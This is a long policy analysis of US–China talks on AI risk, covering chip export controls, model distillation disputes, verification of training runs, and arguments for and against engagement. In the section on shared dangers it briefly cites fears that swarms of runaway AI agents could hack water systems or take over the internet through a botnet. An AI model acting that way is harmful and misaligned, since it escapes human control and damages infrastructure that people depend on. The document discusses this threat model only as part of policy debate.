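China's actions were milder than its words. The Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures", and The Business Times reported that the rule could end a tacit understanding under which Washington avoided new technology curbs and China kept critical minerals flowing. But on 24 November, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony to 10 January. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but retained a "re-escalation switch", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation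 after Nvidia saga* (2026). Beijing thus chose not to apply linkage publicly in November. It may have done so quietly by delaying the next round of AI talks, but there is no direct evidence of this.

China is now building its own export controls. On 16 October it proposed to ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, and it already requires exporters to register them, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came while the two countries were making progress on AI safety. The draft covers some tools useful for safety work, including highly accurate detectors of faked images and AI that finds software flaws. But it also promises simpler licences for open-source releases and joint research, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).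 Its effect on cooperation will therefore depend on the final text.

### Why a proposed limit looks like a trap

Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as traps. Better drafting cannot solve this problem, because the offer itself makes them suspicious. An official in Beijing who receives an American plan to cap training runs will ask why the leading country wants it, and the simplest answer is that the cap would keep China behind. Generous terms may only make the official more suspicious.

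Chen Xia, a columnist in the Chinese province of Shandong, wrote before the Washington summit that the United States wanted global AI rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, according to Asia Times. Bessent had supplied some evidence for this view in May, when he said Washington would put "U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

The US government can also cite past experience as a reason to distrust an attractive offer. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind in a field and obtains easier terms, as many in Washington now believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration.

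The incident channel, which both governments announced within a week of Bessent's proposal, suggests one way to reduce suspicion, since it limits neither country's technology. A proposal that did set limits would be more credible if the proposer gave something up first, for example if Washington offered to have an American model tested under the rules it wanted China to accept. The November chip rule made any such offer harder to believe.

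### The dispute over copying American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers everywhere use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, often through fake accounts.

Distillation, or training one AI model on another's outputs, became a dispute between the two governments in 2026. A White House memorandum in April accused actors mainly based in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, but did not claim that Beijing had endorsed the copying. In September three American security agencies repeated the accusation in a joint advisory. China called the claims unfounded and said distillation was common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

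Anthropic published the largest figure, linking nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its count depends on its own judgment of which accounts were suspicious. But a person familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly why the company's next flagship model was late. This suggests that Z.ai relied on the practice.

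The dispute makes safety talks harder. Engineers comparing how they test models may need to share the models' answers, which American companies want to protect. Washington has also threatened the Chinese companies whose engineers it would need to talk to. Bessent wrote in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert copying that amounted to theft. The Entity List is an American trade blacklist.

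The copying may also be a safety problem. According to the April memorandum, it removes the original model's security protections. If so, both governments have some reason to discuss it, since a model without safeguards is equally useful to criminals in both countries.

The United States and China have already tried once to reach agreement on distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This account comes from an American official, and no Chinese version is public. An agreement against fake accounts and stolen payment cards seems possible, because those are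 easier to identify than illegitimate distillation.

### What each side could check

Verification matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side is tempted to cheat on a limit that nobody can check. The table lists what the two governments could check about AI, from hardware to finished models.

| What to check | How | What it would reveal | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, counts of serial numbers, location signals from the chip | How many chips a company has and where they are | Moderate: shows a country's total computing power |
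| Data centres | Satellite images, heat, electricity use, visits | Size and rough level of activity | Low from outside, higher for visits |
| Training runs | Electricity records, logs kept by the chips, repeats of small parts of the run | Whether a run went over a limit | High: may expose data, methods and the model itself |
| Deployed models | Tests by outsiders, digital fingerprints of the model's files | What the model can do, unless it hides an ability | Low for public models, very high for military and internal ones |

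Satellites can find a data center large enough for the biggest training runs, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. China's draft export rules cover models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, among others, and California's AI safety law uses almost the same threshold. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so a run of that size takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 32,000 chips working for three months. With cooling, those chips would use around 45 megawatts, as much as a small city.

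Chips could help prove their own location, which would reassure Washington, but Beijing worries most about features like this. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within one millisecond cannot be more than about 100 kilometres away. In 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chip. Fudan University's article raises the same fear about the H200, which has to pass through the United States for testing before it reaches China.

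To check a training run more closely, inspectors need records from inside the data centre. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the developer's records and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results match. They would need access to the training data and the model, so the two countries would have to build a secure facility that both trusted. The United States and China have not tried this method together.

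Except for open-weight models, finished models are the hardest to check. Anyone can test a publicly available model, but a company can give inspectors a different version from the one it uses itself. Neither government would let the other examine a military model.

The United States is already building a one-sided form of verification. Under the November rule, exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including for indirect ownership by a Chinese company, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United States will learn more about Chinese use of American chips and reveal nothing in return. A mutual agreement would also have to let China check American data centres, which American companies and security officials would probably oppose.

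Two trends make computing power a less reliable measure. Distillation lets a developer get some of the benefits of another company's large training run without doing its own. Smuggled chips don't appear even in honest sales records, and the Institute for Progress expected them to provide another 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. A limit on training runs could therefore be verifiable and still miss some dangerous models.

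### Those who understand and those who decide

Xiao's "expertise-authority gap" affects negotiations as well as emergencies. Officials have good reason to refuse a proposal if they cannot tell whether it gives away something valuable. Engineers can tell, but they work for companies with their own interests and cannot make commitments for a government.

In November, the incident channel was not yet working and communication depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to several people familiar with the discussions cited in *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, a news report reposted by HeadTopics. These officials can speak for their countries, but they probably could not distinguish a runaway AI agent from deliberate spying. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times how the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end" of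 the channel.

American companies know more than their government about the newest models, and they take part in its pre-release reviews voluntarily. The Chinese state can direct its companies more easily, but American sanctions or accusations of theft can make their engineers unwelcome at a meeting. Xiao also criticises Beijing for asking for technical talks without publishing an agenda, which has let the United States shape most of the proposed subjects.

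The lack of technical expertise at the talks is relatively easy to reduce, since each government could bring specialists. The Trump administration's June documents call for closer work with companies on testing models, but Xiao thinks both governments still need to build much of the necessary capacity. Until they do, a technical agreement could fail because no negotiator can judge whether it is safe to sign.

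### Domestic politics

In Washington, support for the talks comes mainly from Trump and Bessent. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on AI governance. Trump agreed to a dialogue within days, which shows that a president can agree to talks without broad support. But a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and a less formal agreement could end with his presidency, as Biden's dialogue did.

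The pressure grew in November, when the Republicans lost the midterm elections and a scandal broke at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under scrutiny over chip smuggling. Huang soon returned with Trump's support. Mint reported that before the new rule came out, Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed. American officials were competing to look tough on chips while preparing to talk about safety.

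Chen predicted in the summer that Washington would become openly tougher after the elections. The chip rule came less than two weeks after the vote, which fits the prediction, but the scandal is at least as likely to have prompted the rule as a plan to wait until the election was over.

Xi has to prepare for a Communist Party congress in 2027, where observers expect him to win a fourth term, and he is still removing senior officials. According to The Straits Times, this gives him reason to keep relations with the United States stable. That reason probably doesn't make him more willing to accept limits on Chinese AI. He can sign a statement or open a communication line to keep relations calm, but a cap that leaves China behind would be hard to defend at home.

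Beijing is also relying heavily on Trump himself. "Trump is Xi's best option," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, because divisions within the Trump administration led to the latest curbs. That approach may protect the talks for now, but Trump has only two years left in office, and an agreement that depends on his goodwill may not outlast his term.

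### Which obstacles will last

Policy changes could quickly remove several of these obstacles. Washington could stop announcing restrictions just before meetings, move the chip rules to an official who does not lead the safety talks, or withdraw its sanctions threat in return for action against fake accounts. The chip rule may not survive in its present form, because WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear legal authority over rented computing power and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

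Other obstacles would remain under friendlier governments. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a model's files are easy to copy and hide and its military uses are secret. As long as one country is ahead, a freeze would also preserve its lead, while a ceiling would let the other catch up. Better methods could make verification easier over many years, but the conflict over limits would disappear only if the two countries became roughly equal, or if both came to fear the technology more than each other.

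Suspicion between the United States and China can fade if both sides keep small promises for several years, but a single announcement can bring it back.

US chip controls may have permanent effects even if Washington later reverses them. Chinese developers are moving faster towards Huawei and other domestic chips, and the longer they do so, the harder it will be to go back, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If Washington later offered to relax its controls in exchange for safety commitments, Beijing might no longer need the chips. By then, the United States would also have lost much of the information it now gets about Chinese computing power from US sales and customer records, and an agreement might need that information.

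## Is engaging China on AI risk prudent or naive?

Most of the public debate over whether the United States should talk to China about AI risk is among Americans. Few people on either side of the debate expect a treaty soon, but they disagree about whether talks are worth having without one and what Washington should refuse to discuss.

Supporters of engagement usually reason like this:

1. Some AI dangers would harm both countries, whichever of them caused the harm.
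2. Neither country can contain those dangers alone.
3. Talks can change what the other government understands or does.
4. Talking costs little.

Critics make four claims of their own:

1. Beijing uses talks to win relief from export controls, or to gain time.
2. A commitment binds an open society more than a closed one.
3. Technical exchange gives away capability.
4. Earlier bargains with China disappointed.

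Many critics accept that the two countries share some dangers. Their main objection is that talks won't change Chinese conduct, and they also think talks have more drawbacks than supporters admit.

### Do the two countries share the danger?

James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in November 2026 that China's Communist Party did not want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems and their water authorities" any more than Americans did (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). China's spy chief had provided some evidence for this in September, when he published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control. An American official said the article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government (Los Angeles Times, *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026). The spy chief's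 job is to protect the Party, so he probably means what he writes about threats to it, though he may also be seeking a bigger budget.

Washington was also divided. The same week, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and blamed China for the public backlash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). He was responding partly to a public letter from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). Trump nevertheless approved the incident channel less than two weeks later.

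A shared danger can also be more urgent for one side than the other. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire agrees that a terrorist who built a biological weapon with AI could cause a catastrophe in both countries. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about such an attack.

Before the Washington summit, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for talks on "the dangers that neither country can manage alone", according to Anews' *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China* (2026). The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence that China needs American help than that the United States needs Chinese help. China has no authority over OpenAI, while American rules might have prevented both incidents without China's involvement. The case that the United States needs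 China's help becomes stronger as Chinese models improve. Singer expected in May that they would soon match the newest American models at finding security flaws, and no American rule can recall a Chinese model that anyone may download.

### What talks can change, and what they cost

The best evidence that talks can influence Beijing is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that this one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. China had to differ openly with its partner Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Sullivan concludes that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the risks. The Lima case shows that patient diplomacy can change what China is willing to say, but not that China changed anything in its nuclear forces.

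Sullivan and McGuire served in the same White House, where McGuire led policy on AI and China, but they remember the Geneva talks differently. McGuire says American experts explained the gravest shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about chips. Sullivan agrees that the meeting achieved little but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. The published readouts confirm the complaint about chips but list no such areas.

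People who have negotiated with China seem to expect less from official talks than people who meet Chinese experts unofficially. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, asked both groups to rate twelve possible topics for those talks. The seven former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, while the six participants in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly all twelve. The sample is very small, and Kimmel found most of the thirteen people through personal contacts. Both groups are also biased, since negotiators remember their failures and dialogue participants want to believe in their work.

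The direct cost of talks, such as the delegations' salaries and air fares, is trivial compared with the damage they might prevent. Amodei's letter put the possible damage from a swarm at hundreds of billions of dollars. If talks reduced the chance of a $200 billion disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, they would prevent $200 million in expected damage.

But critics worry about other risks, above all the concessions a president might make to keep the talks going. Bessent described the planned "AI protocols" as one of the three most important achievements of Trump's visit to Beijing, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A government that advertises talks like this will find it harder to walk out of them. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan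 in 2022. A dialogue on AI gives Beijing one more thing to suspend, though that is only useful as a punishment if Washington values the talks more than Beijing does.

### Relief from controls, or time

There is little sign so far that AI talks have helped China get relief from export controls, which it has asked for whenever it could. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, five months before he and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI. The rule on rented computing power took effect on the day they met in Shenzhen.

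Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, counts an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains from the year's three summits, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. However, those summits also covered trade, Taiwan and critical minerals. China's control of rare earths, which American industry needs, gives it much more leverage over chip policy than talks about AI safety do.

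The suspicion that Beijing is playing for time has better support. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told Reuters that China's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said of Chinese promises in general that China had learned not to fulfil its side all at once and would do it "step by step". China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods.

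*Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that Washington should judge China by what it carries out rather than by how many agreements it signs. This standard is sensible, and an incident channel can meet it only if the two governments use it to exchange messages.

Prolonging the talks helps China only if the United States holds back in the meantime. If Washington keeps tightening its controls, an extra year of talks may hurt Chinese companies more than it helps them. The danger is that US officials will postpone a justified restriction to protect the next meeting, though they did not do so in November 2026.

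### Whom a promise binds

In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses historical examples to argue against binding commitments. It says a treaty can hurt those who keep it in two ways. First, a rival can withdraw openly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and when Japan left the treaty system in 1934, the other navies had spent years planning around limits that no longer applied to their rival. Second, a rival can cheat in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The institute argues that an AI treaty would be vulnerable to both, because nobody can easily tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules.

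Both cases are weaker evidence against treaties than they look. The United States did not build all the warships the naval treaties allowed, mainly because Congress would not pay for them, so the treaties were not the only reason its fleet was unready. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the United States gave up no weapon it still wanted by joining. The convention may, however, have made it slower to suspect the Soviet programme.

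A more general argument is that journalists, courts and employees would expose an American violation, while China could hide one. This is true of a limit on training runs. But the American system also makes promises easier to escape. A president can drop a predecessor's commitment, as happened to Biden's dialogue, and companies that never signed it can ignore it unless Congress passes a law. The Chinese government can order its companies to comply if it wants to.

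The objection matters much less when governments promise only to communicate. R Street itself praises the Cold War hotline as a model, but Washington and Moscow set up that hotline through a signed agreement, which the institute's advice to sign nothing would have ruled out. The institute really opposes agreements that limit American technology.

Remler, who attended the Geneva talks, and Jacob Stokes make a similar point about military AI in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). They argue that the United States has already published principles on military AI, so its diplomats can ask China to adopt comparable ones without accepting new limits. Remler and Stokes also argue that talking doesn't mean making concessions, since a government can use the same channel to warn a rival how it will respond to an attack.

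### What a technical exchange gives away

Semafor reported that Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, doubts that China is "a trustworthy partner" and sees a "likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft". Andy Kim, another Democrat, was open to talks once he had seen the details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them, so the division does not follow party lines.

Singer answers this worry by limiting what the talks would cover. He suggests that testers could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. But they should not explain which prompts make a model reveal sensitive data, or share the specialist biological knowledge that goes into a test. He also wants American developers to help officials decide what is safe to say, though officials should remember that developers have their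 own interests.

These limits seem workable for a meeting with an agreed agenda, but they depend on officials knowing which details matter. Companies may set stricter limits. Anthropic refused to let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. Such a refusal protects the model and means Chinese experts must judge its dangers from what Anthropic publishes.

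### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

Both camps cite the promise Obama and Xi made in September 2015 that their countries would not steal each other's business secrets through hacking. It is the closest precedent for an AI commitment between the two countries because it concerned software, secret conduct and private companies.

American firms had complained for years about hackers linked to the Chinese state. In May 2014 the US government charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies, and in April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to sanction foreigners who profited from such theft. A few days before Xi's first state visit that September, officials from both countries settled the terms of an agreement on cybertheft in a late-night negotiation at a Washington hotel. Two former American officials who took part told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that the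 Chinese gave in because they feared sanctions that would spoil the visit. Wiseman and Dilanian (2015), in *US-China agreement on hackers marks progress on cybertheft issue*, also mentioned "a bit of arm-twisting" by Obama.

The two governments announced the result in parallel statements on 25 September (McConnell 2015, *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*). According to the text Kimmel quotes, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking with the intent of giving its companies a competitive advantage.

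That wording still allowed governments to spy on armies and ministries, and to steal a company's designs for military use. A government could also claim to know nothing about a private hacker. To prove a violation, the victim had to show who broke in and why. Kimmel calls the pledge "short-lived and unenforceable" and points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. The text contained no penalty, though the threat of American sanctions remained.

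American officials were cautious from the start. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate within days that he was "somewhat of a sceptic". Obama said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions", according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank.

The early evidence was mixed. In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to China had tried to hack several American technology and drug companies, beginning the day after the announcement. But unnamed American officials told the Washington Post that they had seen less hacking from China, according to Fortune (2015).

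The best figures showing a fall in break-ins came in June 2016 from FireEye, another American security company. It counted about 60 a month by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so the pledge cannot explain all of it. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hackers and the threat of sanctions.

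FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected. Around this time, China was moving much of its hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful, so better concealment may explain part of the fall.

There is better evidence that the hacking resumed than of how much resumed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that Chinese conduct had worsened over the previous year and was well outside the agreement. The next month, the United States charged two men with stealing from companies in at least a dozen countries while working for China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, part of that campaign had continued through the years when hacking seemed to be falling. China denied the accusations. No public count comparable with FireEye's shows how close the thefts came to their earlier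 level.

This evidence suggests that American pressure reduced one kind of Chinese hacking for two or three years, and that the pledge played some part. Supporters of engagement can also point to the pledge's effect on other governments. Carnegie Endowment (2021) argues that the deal made it much easier to spread a broader rule against commercial cyber theft, which the G20 countries endorsed two months later. Critics can answer that a rule is of limited use if the country it was mainly aimed at breaks it. Even Remler and Stokes, who favour talks, call China's compliance poor.

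The United States gave up little by making the pledge, which weakens the claim that such promises bind only the honest party. Washington said it already did not steal secrets for American companies. Obama gave up the sanctions he had prepared, but he could have revived them. The episode also lends some support to McGuire's side of the argument, because Beijing acted when it faced a specific threat with a date attached.

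For AI, the most direct parallel is the dispute over distillation, the copying of American models using their answers. Even full compliance with the 2015 pledge would probably not stop it. The White House has not accused the Chinese government of endorsing the copying, so Beijing would not be breaking a pledge not to "knowingly support" it. A new promise would have to oblige each government to act against companies that copy models once it is told about them.

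### Positions between the two poles

Few people in this debate want either unconditional cooperation or no talks at all. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China's Communist Party, comes closest to wanting unconditional cooperation. He supports a binding treaty that inspectors can verify. But IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* reports that he accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot of censorship and of supporting China's military. He had also asked them to join American laboratories in slowing development, and none replied by his deadline of 22 September.

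Sullivan would talk to China while keeping export controls. He writes that he worked hard in government to preserve the American lead and that diplomacy is essential "precisely because of this intense competition". Singer agrees and would reject any bargain that trades chips for safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that Washington needed "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests". The weakness of this position is that China also decides what it wants to discuss and has never accepted chips as a separate subject.

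Others, including Bessent, would talk to China only while the United States leads in AI. Bessent also saw that lead as the reason Beijing was interested in guardrails, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

McGuire would combine talks with pressure. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply with an agreement for fear of being caught cheating. Until then, he expects no effective agreement. But after the September summit, VOA reported, he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks.

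McGuire's plan has two problems. First, a country that is two years ahead has little reason to accept limits on itself, and he concedes that China would have little leverage. Second, Cold War history only partly supports the plan. He notes that Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet Union was well behind. But the Soviet Union responded by building missiles as fast as it could, and the two countries limited their long-range missiles only in 1972, when they were roughly equal. Kimmel sees the same pattern today in China, which seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind.

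Amodei has argued for both a lead over China and restraint. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he called the chip controls "even more existentially important" after a Chinese company nearly matched American models. In a later text, Anthropic advised democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". But in a September 2026 letter, Amodei asked for a slower pace and international cooperation. The two positions are consistent if a lead lets American companies slow down without being overtaken. Chinese readers may notice that the controls also benefit Anthropic by holding back its competitors.

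The narrowest position is to talk only about threats from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Bessent described the purpose of the talks this way in May, before the agenda grew to include incidents and military decisions. Xiao, at Tsinghua, would start with the same threats and then broaden the talks. She thinks the question is no longer whether to cooperate "but where", and calls sustained dialogue "a strategic necessity". Chinese supporters of engagement also face suspicion at home, since Chinese state media have accused Washington of using AI safety as cover for a blockade.

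Talks limited to threats from non-state actors avoid most of the arguments about who is ahead. But they also leave out accidents caused by the leading companies' own AI agents, including the most serious known incidents of 2026.

### What should change each side's mind

Supporters of engagement should become more doubtful if Chinese delegations spend several rounds of talks on export controls and bring no one who tests models. They should also worry if the United States relaxes a chip rule in return for a statement that doesn't commit China to any observable action. Their case would be hurt most if Chinese officials were found to have known that a Chinese model had caused serious harm in the United States and not used the incident channel.

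Critics of engagement would have reason to reconsider if China reported an embarrassing failure before the Americans found out about it. Such a report would gain Beijing neither chips nor time, so it would be hard to explain as a tactic. Critics would also have reason to reconsider if China kept the AI talks going through a dispute over Taiwan or new chip controls. The controls of November 2026 were a first test, but there is no confirmation that the talks planned for that month took place, so nobody outside the two governments can say how China responded.

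Friendly official summaries of the talks shouldn't persuade either side of this debate, because both governments can publish them without giving anything up. An unused channel for reporting AI incidents is equally weak evidence until there has been an incident to report.

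## Subjects on which an agreement could be built

A subject is a good candidate for a US–China agreement on AI if it passes four tests.

1. **Shared interest.** Each government is better off if both keep the agreement, whatever happens on other subjects.
2. **Little transfer.** The two sides can do the work without teaching each other how to build more powerful AI or better weapons.
3. **Checking.** Each side has some way to notice if the other breaks its word.
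4. **Someone to do it.** Each country has people with the knowledge and the authority to carry the agreement out.

A subject can be worth pursuing even if it does badly on one test. For example, nobody can verify compliance with the Lima statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it needs little verification because neither leader wants to hand that decision to a machine.

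Two studies from 2025 help with the tests of shared interest and transfer. They deal much less with who would carry out an agreement.

### Where the two countries' documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones, mostly from 2023 or later. They found the government texts through a digital policy database and a Concordia AI report, and added papers from leading AI companies. They left out local laws, court decisions, think-tank reports and international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

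The researchers checked the documents line by line against a list of risks and governance methods adapted from a Georgetown University archive of AI policy, and identified 430 passages. Two researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each item. They rated the overlap strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if it also showed important differences, and weak if most of it differed.

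The researchers found strong overlap between the two countries on only four items. Both worry about unreliable AI systems and about users who know too little about the systems they use. Both also want to consult companies and academics, and to use AI itself for safety, for instance to find flaws in software. Most of the subjects that matter for safety talks showed moderate overlap, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations, outside audits, licensing and watermarks. Overlap was weak on privacy, risk assessments, disclosure, liability and "input controls", which limit the data or computing power developers may use.

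Agreement rated "moderate" can still leave a large gap between American and Chinese positions. On chemical and biological weapons, the question in Biden's executive order was how much AI helps someone build a weapon beyond what the internet already offers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the mention from a later draft. American and Chinese documents are closer on theft, since both call for protecting model weights.

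Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for AI abilities that threaten national security, with a subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. They would leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies, and labels for AI-generated content to an industry association. Unofficial dialogues could discuss newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power.

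The sample is lopsided, though. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, compared with about one in eight of the American ones. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's rescinded executive order. The study therefore partly compares Chinese companies with a former American administration. The Chinese standard on generative AI also changed significantly during the study.

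Siddiqui and colleagues add that documents may not show how governments apply their rules, and that the subjects on which governments agree may not be the most valuable ones to discuss. For example, two governments that fully agree AI should be reliable might gain little from meeting about it.

### What cooperation gives away

Bucknall and colleagues look at the test of transfer. They identify four risks that a country takes when it works on AI safety with a rival:

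- The work makes AI more powerful everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, began partly as a safety method and also made models more useful.
- The rival gains more than its partner does.
- The work exposes other secrets. Researchers who want to estimate how AI could attack a power grid may need to know how that grid works.
- The rival uses its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

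They then rate four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Rival gains more | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (shared procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification tools | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
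| Infrastructure (shared software and computers) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification tools are easier subjects than evaluations and infrastructure. They do not rank the areas within each pair, and they do not advise against the harder ones.

Protocols are the most suitable subject because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often use international standards to their own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues say China has used standards that its own firms promoted to impose demands on foreign companies, but they consider such cases exceptions.

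Evaluations are riskier because a tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing so can also improve the model. Telling early models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. A precise test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress.

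The researchers assigned the risk ratings by judgment, without a scoring procedure, and rated no subject in the table above "moderate". That seems lenient for joint tests of biological weapons knowledge, which the paper recognises can reveal specialist information. The study also does not assess the benefits of cooperation, so a low-risk subject may be unimportant.

The two studies are not fully independent. Saad Siddiqui was a lead researcher on both and works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS scientists' meetings. The second study has 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution. Chinese experts might well have rated verification tools as riskier, given Beijing's suspicion that American chips contain backdoors.

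### Seven subjects against the four tests

The table applies the four tests to seven possible subjects. It omits the incident channel because the two governments have already agreed to set one up.

| Subject | Shared interest | Little transfer | Checking | Someone to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors | Strong: neither government wants to arm terrorists or criminals | Good for security standards, poor if companies reveal their actual defences | Partial: anyone can see an open release, but thefts may stay hidden | Partial: companies hold the models, and American reviews are voluntary |
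| Sharing test methods before release | Fairly strong, though the countries test for different things | Good for procedures, poor for biological and cyber tests | An exchange needs little | Good: both countries have institutions that test models |
| Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attack | Mixed: both fear criminals, but each may want to threaten the other's networks | Good for a list of protected targets, poor for details of software flaws | Weak: investigators must first identify the attacker | Partial: civilian ministries can warn operators but cannot bind the armed forces |
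| Extending the nuclear pledge to warning systems | Strong on avoiding false alarms, weaker on limiting AI | Good for a statement, poor for technical details | Almost none | Weak: the officials who lead the AI talks do not run warning systems |
| Joint work on verification tools | Moderate: the tools matter only if governments later want limits | Good, except for chip hardware | Good if the researchers publish their work | Good for universities, weaker where chipmakers must help |
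| Limits on autonomous replication | Strong in principle | Fairly good for simple tests, poor for details of security | Partial: outsiders can test open models but not closed ones | Partial: developers could act, but neither government has adopted such a limit |
| Coordinated slowdown | Weak: the leader and the follower want different terms | Good for the promise itself, poor for the inspections it would need | Weak | Weak: Washington opposes it and might need a new law |

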